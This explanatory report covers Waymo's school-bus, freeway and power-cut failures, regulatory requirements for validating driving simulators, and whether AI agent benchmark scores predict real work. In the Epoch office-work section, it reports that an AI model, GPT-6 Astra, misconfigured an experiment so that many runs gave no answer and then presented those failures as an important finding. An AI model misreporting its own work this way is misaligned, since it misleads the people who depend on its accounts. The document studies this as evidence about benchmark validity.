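Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the arm folds back. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. A news report of the incident led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had occurred.

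In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release of 20 August, which it rolled out widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that made them avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting at a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. By Waymo's account, the feature had not caused this with the old predictions.

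Waymo tests each release before approving it, and obeying traffic rules is one of its release criteria, but the company hasn't published what its tests of the August release covered or how the cars performed. Waymo must have foreseen the hazard of school buses, since the older feature was designed to handle them. The tests may have included too few scenes in which a car waits a long time beside a school bus, or they may have measured the wrong thing. The fault caused no collisions, so a simulated test that checked only for collisions would have passed every one of these incidents.

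### The fix and the violations that followed it

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating why its cars were passing more school buses. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo wrote in its filing with NHTSA that it deployed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November after "successful validation", but it didn't describe that validation. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

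Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing drivers, kept its own count of violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported a letter in which the district listed 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about the updates. The later totals come from CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

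| Date | Violations in Austin since the school year began |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | 14 |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Early December 2025 | 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 |

According to The Robot Report, in one of the first 19 cases the car passed just after a student had crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road.

Waymo was still rolling out the fix between 5 and 20 November, so some of the cars involved in the five violations in that period may not have had it yet. Those violations are therefore weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought. The five after that are stronger evidence. They occurred over eight weeks that included the Christmas holiday, so their rate was not clearly lower than that of the 19 violations in the three months before.

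On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped service during those hours and whether it would file a recall (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the suspension. It believed that the update had already made its cars better than human drivers near school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*), but Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse.

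Human drivers break this rule too, and some of the videos mentioned by Education Week (2026) show them passing the bus alongside the Waymo. But neither claim can be checked without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle, and for every test and simulation it had run or planned on the problem.

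In December Waymo also held a data-collection day with school buses, after the Austin district offered to help. Recordings of real lights and stop arms can make simulated buses more realistic and help a car recognise them. They would do less to fix the fault in the recall, which was in the car's decision to drive on after it had stopped for the bus.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, including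 one that had been waiting behind the Waymo.

The software stopped correctly and asked a sensible question, so a simulation in which the assistant always answers correctly would have counted this as a success. If a car asked for help at one stopped bus in 20, and assistants answered wrongly one time in 50, their errors would cause a violation at one bus in 1,000 even if the software made no mistakes. To predict the violation rate, a developer would have to test the assistants too, with the same camera images and time pressure as in service. Waymo hasn't published any such test.

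### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix in November 2025. The agency will look at what caused those later incidents.

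Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential. If it counted all 14 that Austin recorded before 5 November 2025, at least 15 must have happened after the fix.

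The fix may still have had an effect. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards covers roughly nine school months and a larger fleet. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, most would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. The agency's count does show that the update didn't end the problem, and the company evidently didn't discover this in its own validation.

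Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. Several months without a citation are encouraging, but violations could still have occurred, because a citation requires someone to see the violation and the police to act on it. Waymo's own monitoring found the first event that the company linked to the fault, and no citation followed. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

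### How many clean encounters would be enough

By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. If there were one violation, it would need about 4,740 encounters in total.

A track test isn't a practical way to collect 2,995 encounters. Fremont's group managed about 25 runs with a dummy pedestrian in half a day, and at that pace the test would take 120 half-days. A day of data collection can supply scenes for a simulator, but not enough encounters to establish a rate. Collecting them on the road is much easier, since a fleet that met 300 stopped buses each school day would have enough in ten days. Test drivers in the cars could prevent the violations during those days and still record them.

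The calculation treats the encounters as independent trials. Three thousand stops on sunny suburban streets would be weak evidence of how a vehicle responds to a bus half-hidden behind a lorry at dusk, or to one seen from a side street, as in Atlanta. Waymo could simulate 2,995 encounters in an evening, but the result would apply only to simulated buses.

One violation in 1,000 encounters also isn't a strict target for a large fleet. At 300 school bus encounters a day over 180 school days, it allows 54 violations a year. To show that there would be fewer than one a year, Waymo would need 162,000 encounters without a violation, which would take three school years. No test could therefore provide the guarantee that Austin's school district demanded. The district could reasonably have asked Waymo to state a violation rate and the number of encounters used to calculate it.

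### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars blocked traffic. Waymo temporarily suspended its service, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said it was looking into the incident.

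A car tested alone at a dark junction might well have passed, because remote assistants would have answered its request within seconds. But if the assistants can handle 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive each minute, 150 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. A developer has to simulate the whole fleet and the people who support it to find this problem in advance. If Waymo had run simulations of such an event, it has not made them public.

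### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures also came in clusters. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

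Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had new software on all of them by 29 June. Eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released another update to keep its cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three days later three cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

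This time the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November, because the incursions had recurred after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to a spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). A car that seemed to try to get round a police rolling roadblock also contributed to the decision. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a recall on 19 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and has no final remedy yet. There were no injuries or collisions in the closed lanes.

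Thirteen of these incursions happened on three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to keep misreading the same row of cones until someone intervenes, whereas after one human driver misreads it, the next may read it correctly. Shared software also weakens the evidence from miles driven without incident. If a fleet passes one well-marked closure 3,000 times without trouble, that is closer to one trial than to 3,000, so the relevant count is the number of different closures it has met.

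Waymo's expansion into new areas includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Roadworks are a familiar hazard, so the testing is more likely to have missed rare layouts than roadworks in general. After May, though, Waymo's engineers had 13 real incursions they could rebuild and vary in simulation. New incidents in October suggest that the variations were too close to the originals, or that the simulated cones and signs differed from real ones in a way that affected the software. Waymo hasn't published results that would show which explanation is correct.

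Two other recalls in 2026 fit the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that may cause a car on a faster road to slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other, filed on the same day as the freeway recall, followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Police directions and blocked views are both familiar, but losing sight of an officer partway through an instruction is unusual.

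### Sorting the failures by cause

| Failure | Most likely cause | Simulation results from before it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Situation missing from the design, and probably from the tests | Not public |
| Cruise, left turn and bus | Familiar road users, wrongly predicted | Not public |
| Cruise, dragging | Rare sequence, probably missing from the tests | Not public |
| Cruise, children (no crash) | Warning from simulation, cars kept in service | Leaked in part |
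| Waymo, buses in autumn 2025 | Fault introduced by an update | Not public |
| Waymo, bus on 12 January 2026 | Remote assistant's error | Not public |
| Waymo, power cut | Too many requests for help at once | Not public |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Familiar hazard in layouts that the software misread or gave too little weight | Not public |

Koopman's argument about omitted hazards fits the Uber and Cruise pedestrian crashes best. But the hazards in all of these cases were ordinary. Every developer plans for pedestrians, buses and traffic cones, and the tests seem to have missed particular combinations or sequences. More realistic tests might have helped with the closed lanes, but not with the remote assistant or the power cut, where the failure lay outside the car.

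Most of these classifications could change because so few results have been published. If Waymo's tests of the August release showed cars driving past school buses, that case would be reclassified from a fault that testing missed to a warning that the company ignored. NHTSA has asked for the documents that would show whether they did.

### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% below the human benchmark, but its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Both can be true because the crash rate combines all kinds of scenes, and school buses appear in a tiny share of them. In the following example, the totals match Waymo's record and the human benchmark, but the split by scene type is invented.

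| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At stopped school buses | 1 | 5 |
| Everywhere else | 376 | 62 |
| Total | 377 | 67 |

The robotaxis are five times as dangerous at school buses and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

Most violations also end without a crash. If one in 10,000 injured a child, 50 violations would cause an average of 0.005 injuries. Waymo's fleet has two or three injury crashes of all kinds each week, so counting violations reveals the problem years before it could be detected in the crash record.

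A commenter on Koopman's article argued that a fleet that prevents many deaths may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. A simple calculation supports this. If Waymo had suspended service during school hours and average human drivers had driven the same trips, there would have been about three more injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo's cars commit ten violations in that distance, the suspension would prevent more injuries than it caused only if more than about one in three violations injured someone. The comparison is rough because a child hit beside a bus may be hurt far worse than people in a typical injury crash.

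But Waymo had alternatives to suspension. Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used online bus-tracking data to route them away from stops. Either would have kept most of the benefit while the engineers worked on the fault. Waymo did withdraw its cars from the freeways while it looked for a remedy, although nobody had been hurt there either.

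## What regulators require of simulation evidence

No U.S. federal rule required Waymo to show anyone its simulation results before it released the software that drove past stopped school buses. In the European Union, a public authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. A maker that relies on simulation must also convince the authority that the simulator is trustworthy, through a process called a credibility assessment.

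### How the EU assesses a simulator

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to driverless vehicles that work in a set area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. It treats their risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of manually driven vehicles doing comparable work in comparable situations. Manufacturers can use simulation as part of their evidence that the vehicles meet this standard.

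A maker that wants to use simulation to show that its driverless minibus merges safely behind lorries must first state what the simulator is for and where its results stop being valid. It might, for example, claim validity only for dry roads and speeds up to 90 kilometres an hour. It must also describe the whole chain of software tools, justify its modelling assumptions and list the sources of uncertainty. The assessment ends by setting the limits within which the maker can use simulated results, which in this example would exclude merges on ice.

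How much scrutiny a simulation tool needs depends on how badly people could be hurt if it were wrong and how much its results influence the driving system. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about those in between.

The maker must also manage the simulator as carefully as a product. It must record what changed in each release, keep every version that produced evidence for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used for it. Even if a simulated lorry driver behaves randomly, engineers must be able to rerun a merge exactly. The maker must also document the training of the people who validate and use the simulator, and the quality of the data they use.

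Next, engineers check that the software solves its equations correctly. They look for bugs, estimate rounding and other numerical errors, and change the inputs slightly to see which affect the result most. For the merge, tyre grip will probably matter more than the lorry's length.

A simulator can solve its equations correctly and still model the brakes inaccurately, so the maker then compares its results with physical measurements. These can include how often the sensors detect the lorry, how speed changes over time, or when braking begins. Under the regulation, the maker can validate parts such as the camera and brakes separately or test the whole simulator. But small errors in separate parts can add up, which is one reason for the last step.

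In that step, the maker works out how wrong the simulated result could be. It estimates the uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and the model's structure, and calculates their combined effect on the result. Suppose the minibus is travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, or 25 metres per second, and has to stop for a stationary lorry. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 44.6 metres. If the real brakes could be 5% weaker than the simulated ones, it might need another 2.3 metres. If the real cameras could detect the lorry 0.2 seconds later, it would travel 5 metres further before braking. To allow for both errors, the maker would need the simulated minibus to stop with more than 7 metres to spare.

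All this goes into a document the regulation calls a simulation handbook. The authority must assess the maker's documents and may also carry out physical tests to check the complete simulator.

### How close is close enough

The EU's rules for assessing simulators set no numerical tolerance. The manufacturer chooses the measure and the tolerance, then justifies that tolerance for the test in question. The regulation does give numbers for testing the vehicle itself. For example, the vehicle must avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more, and a dummy cyclist that crosses its lane at 15 kilometres an hour.

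Regulators have good reason not to set one tolerance for every simulator, because an error that is harmless on an open road could be dangerous when the minibus passes a cyclist. But the maker has an interest in a loose tolerance. A maker that set its threshold at a correlation of 0.9 could have passed most of the comparisons in Volvo's track tests, despite acceleration errors of up to 37%. An authority could reject that threshold, but it would have no official figure to cite, and another authority might accept the same threshold.

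The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them. This is very hard to show for close decisions. On the test track, one version of Fremont's pedestrian scene produced both comfortable gaps and a near miss. A simulator validated only on the comfortable runs would have given little warning of the near miss.

### The United Nations rules

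The UN's guidance on testing automated driving similarly combines audits, simulation, track tests and road tests, according to DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French transport ministry document. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, reports that in 2024 UN experts considered a proposal to turn the guidance on simulators into legal provisions.

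Those provisions are now part of two sets of rules with different legal force. The first is a global technical regulation, which the United States, China, the EU, Britain and eight other parties voted to establish on 24 June 2026, with three abstentions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Each party still has to decide whether to adopt it at home. The second, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that they would adopt it unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

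The new global rules require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, found no quantitative performance requirements. For example, one provision is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The maker has to argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is reasonable, and authorities judge whether the maker's simulations are suitable evidence.

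The draft's requirements for simulators resemble the EU's. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, published by a company that sells simulation software, reports that the draft requires makers to document assumptions and numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. A late amendment added a requirement to state each simulator's scope and limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

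Regulation 185 also requires the maker to show that its tests cover the operational design domain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a provision under which assessors check the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. The maker must explain the metrics and targets it used. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, presents the regulation as a rejection of mileage as evidence, although the regulation still requires real-world testing.

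Coverage targets can show which listed hazards haven't been tested, but they can't reveal hazards missing from the list. If a maker lists 1,000 combinations of road, weather and traffic and tests 950 of them, its coverage is 95% even if the list omits a construction worker holding a loose stop sign. The regulation requires makers to draw scenarios from data and random generation as well as expert knowledge, which should make the list more complete.

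Assessors can choose scenarios for their own tests. A proposed explanation of the draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let them run these tests in simulation. This would catch a manufacturer that had chosen only easy scenarios, but if the assessors used the manufacturer's simulator, its errors would affect their results too.

In September 2026, Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 had no provisions for assessing some of its requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Experts are due to submit final draft amendments by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

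### Britain and China

Under Britain's retained version of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a general vehicle-approval law, a maker must tell the authority about any change to a simulator's model or software that is likely to invalidate the earlier validation. The authority may then require a new validation. These rules aren't specific to driverless cars, but they are relevant to them because evidence about an old simulator may not hold for a new version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and the European Commission have also proposed using Regulation 185's approach as a basis for virtual testing in other vehicle rules.

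China told the UN group in January 2026 that its national regulation was based on the global draft but had more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). Chinese researchers had earlier proposed testing obedience to traffic rules in simulation, on closed sites and on roads, using 398 criteria across 12 driving tasks (GlobalAutoRegs (2025)). The proposal was not a legal requirement, but tests of this kind could catch faults like Waymo's school bus violations.

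### Self-certification in the United States

American makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve a vehicle type before sale. Federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective, which suits tests of brakes or mirrors better than the assessment of a safety case. Sidley notes that no federal regulation yet covers automated driving itself. A maker can therefore sell a compliant vehicle without a simulator score.

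The UN vote didn't change US requirements. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the United States would have to go through its own process to adopt any of the text, and a country that can't adopt it gives written notice of the reason. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the UN text into its regulations, but expects it to influence American regulators and companies.

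NHTSA judges automated driving mainly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In 2026 it asked for permission to continue collecting crash reports for three more years, with fewer demands on companies (NHTSA). It is also updating its voluntary guidance. The update may cover safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the public can comment until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

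This system makes simulator predictions easier to check because it lets companies build up large road records. Without Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, there would be little to compare with any simulation. But other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's Cybercab

Two federal cases in 2026 concerned robotaxis without steering wheels. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption and in July received approval for a limited commercial service. Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs itself without applying for an exemption, although they have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation into the process and technical data behind that certification.

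Both cases depend on how standards written for cars with human drivers apply to cars without the usual controls. The problem extends well beyond these two companies. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined 81 federal standards to see how they apply to unusual designs, including automated vehicles.

Whether a car meets equipment standards is little evidence of how well it drives. A car without a brake pedal may correctly stop for a school bus that a car with every required control drives past. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves. If it does, the Cybercab's missing pedal will no longer be a legal obstacle, even if Tesla's software hasn't changed. Zoox's approval and the investigation of Tesla therefore don't show which company's driving system is better.

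### California's permits

To get a commercial permit in California, a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage and submit a safety case. Simulation can support particular claims in the safety case.

The California DMV can still restrict a fleet after deployment, as it did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November. A company also cannot omit a system failure from its reports, even if a simulated replay of the failure was harmless.

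### Whether regulators check the predictions

EU law comes closest to requiring a test of predictive validity. Under the 2022 regulation, manufacturers must report any crash that causes an injury needing medical help, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a set threshold. Each year they must also show that their vehicles' record is consistent with the safety performance assessed before sale. They report yearly totals per kilometre or hour of driving, so authorities can calculate crash rates.

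The regulation doesn't define how large a difference counts as inconsistent, and a large one could go unnoticed in a small fleet. Waymo's cars each drive roughly 50,000 miles a year, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across the fleet. Fifty such cars would have fewer than two injury crashes a year, so if a simulator predicted half the true rate, the error would probably go undetected. A fleet of 1,500 would have about 50 injury crashes a year against a prediction of 25, and the error would be obvious.

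The EU also limits how quickly such a fleet can grow. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), makers can register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year under the existing scheme. The Commission is lifting the limit first for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. The cap reduces risk to the public but also slows the collection of evidence about serious crashes.

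None of the rules and notices above compares a manufacturer's simulation evidence with its vehicles' later crashes. EU authorities may have made such comparisons privately, since they receive the yearly reports, which are not public. Regulation 185 is too new to have a track record.

The European Commission has tested whether some driving measures can distinguish crashes from normal driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it used recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With that score, the measure would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time to a possible collision scored 0.832.

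These results could help regulators choose warning signs to monitor, but they don't validate a simulator. The measures may also be poor at predicting crash rates, because crashes are rare. Suppose a warning threshold catches 80% of crashes but flags 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in a million ends in a crash, the threshold will produce about 250,000 false alarms for every crash it catches. Because almost all the alarms are false, a fleet could have far fewer of them and still crash as often as before.

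To check a simulation requirement, outsiders would need the same basic facts as for any crash prediction: the predicted rate, the software version, and the miles and crashes later recorded with it. They would also need:

- the margin of error of the predicted rate, for each severity of crash
- the version of the simulator behind the prediction, and the operational design domain it covered
- the predictions for all releases, including any that the maker or regulator rejected, so that a company can't publish only its successes

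How the regulator used the prediction would also matter. If it accepted a forecast of two injury crashes per million miles and the fleet had four, the simulator was wrong. If it instead rejected the simulation and approved the vehicle based on road tests, the same crash record would be little help in judging the simulation requirement.

EU manufacturers should already have much of this information, because they must keep each simulator version and trace its results. They may have good reasons to keep recordings and software details confidential, but a predicted crash rate and a version number would reveal much less, and authorities could publish them alongside the yearly totals.

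## Whether benchmark scores of AI agents predict their performance in use

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. Like driving systems, agents go through closed-loop tests before release, and developers publish the scores. Customers want to know how often an agent will do their own work properly and how often it will do damage. Researchers can compare an agent's scores with its ordinary work much sooner than they can compare simulator scores with crashes, because an agent can finish several jobs in a day and a person can inspect each one.

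### How an agent benchmark works

An agent benchmark gives an agent a task in an environment that its actions can change, and a grader, usually a program, scores the result. The environment is often a sandbox, a computer that testers have closed off so that the agent's mistakes stay inside it. If the agent deletes a file it needs later, it has to notice and recover.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Suppose a user reports that adding a month to 31 January causes an error in a calendar program. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent receives this report and the code as it stood before the human fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, and nobody reads the code. Tests that failed before the human fix must now pass,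 and tests that passed before must still pass, in case the agent has broken something else. The score is the share of problems on which both sets pass.

In a customer-service test, a second language model plays the customer. Suppose a passenger wants to move a flight to Friday, and the fare allows changes only for a fee. The agent has to find the booking in a small database that stands in for the airline's system, read the airline's rules, explain the fee, get the passenger's consent and change the record. The grader then compares the database with the correct final version, so an agent that never mentions the fee can still pass. The simulated passenger raises the same problem as the simulated van driver in log replay, since real passengers may be angrier or give the wrong booking number.

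When a program can't check the result, people write a rubric, a list of criteria that good work should meet. Epoch AI gives the example of APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks from their own fields. Its environments contain many files unrelated to the task, as a real office computer would.

### Code that passes the tests

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked whether software projects would accept the code that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, from three projects.

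The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only about 68% of them, so some rejections reflect one reviewer's taste. METR corrected for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would accept its patches on 25%, the corrected acceptance rate is 25/0.68, or about 37%, and the gap between passing and acceptance shrinks from 35 percentage points to 23. METR's average gap was 35 points without the correction and 24 with it.

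Even after the correction, about half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed the review. Some only ignored the project's style rules, but others broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. When the maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem.

METR's results suggest that the benchmark doesn't always rank models correctly, because some lose more points in review than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and its successor, Claude 4 Opus, on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers would accept barely rose. Most of the newer model's gain consisted of patches that worked but were badly written. GPT-5 did about as well as Claude 4 Opus on the tests, but its code quality was substantially lower than that of Anthropic's models.

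METR doesn't treat the gap as evidence of a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after reviewers comment on it, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. All five models are more than a year old, so the gap may be different for current ones.

### Whether agents save developers time

An agent whose patches need repair can still be useful if fixing them is quicker than writing the code from scratch. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, according to METR (2026), although the developers had expected the tools to speed them up. This happened even though the best models at the time could already solve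 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but it no longer trusts the design. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and some left out the tasks they expected AI to help with most. If a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer leaves the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

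METR (2026) concluded from the new data that recent models speed developers up materially, probably by more than the raw figures suggest. Some developers also run several agents at once, so the time one task takes is a poor measure of how much they get done. Benchmark scores and real productivity have therefore both risen since early 2025, but the trial can't be used to predict how much productivity will rise for a given rise in scores.

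### Research tasks and office work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference software, which runs a finished model.

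This average depends on the mix of tasks, much as a crash rate depends on how often a car meets each type of scene. If nine tasks in ten were training checks and the tenth was inference coding, the agents would complete about 74% of them. If the proportions were reversed, they would complete 30%. A company can't apply the 46% to itself unless its tasks resemble OpenAI's, and few companies have staff with as much practice in instructing agents.

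Epoch AI tested agents on its own office work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt without help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric points on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test.

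A partial score can make work look much better than it is. Suppose a job has ten independent requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one. It meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. If the chance per requirement rises to 95%, it meets all ten 60% of the time. A model's score can therefore rise steadily for a long while with almost no usable work, before usable work becomes common. Epoch has seen this change in one task, simple charting. It dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

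Epoch repeated the comparison in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A top score on the index therefore didn't mean that a model was ready for this employer's work. The index may still rank models roughly in the right order. In October GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, and the two were about level on Epoch's tasks.

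The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter test than a rubric. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, are worth $144,000 in all. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and count only those that are at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out, eight months earlier according to The Decoder. The Decoder gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, which is higher by about one project.

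All these comparisons cover only a few models. A rank correlation between scores and useful work would be as unstable with METR's five models or Epoch's six as it was with small groups of planners. The models also change faster than researchers can study them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

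### Faulty graders and leaked answers

A grader can be too strict as well as too lax. In an audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI traced many faults to where the tasks come from. The people who wrote the original reports, code and tests were working together, often over long discussions, and weren't writing an exam. Their tests may check for one particular fix and reject another that works equally well. In the calendar example, the report might specify only that the program shouldn't crash, while the tests require the answer 28 February. An agent that returns 1 March would fail even though it was never told which date to return.

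Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, which would be 25 to 50 of the 500. Flawed tasks could change which of two models ranks higher when they score 92% and 94%, a difference of ten tasks, but matter little when the scores are 40% and 60%. Other benchmarks may be worse. In October 2026 Epoch reviewed eight of them, rated one as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't judge the other four for lack of information.

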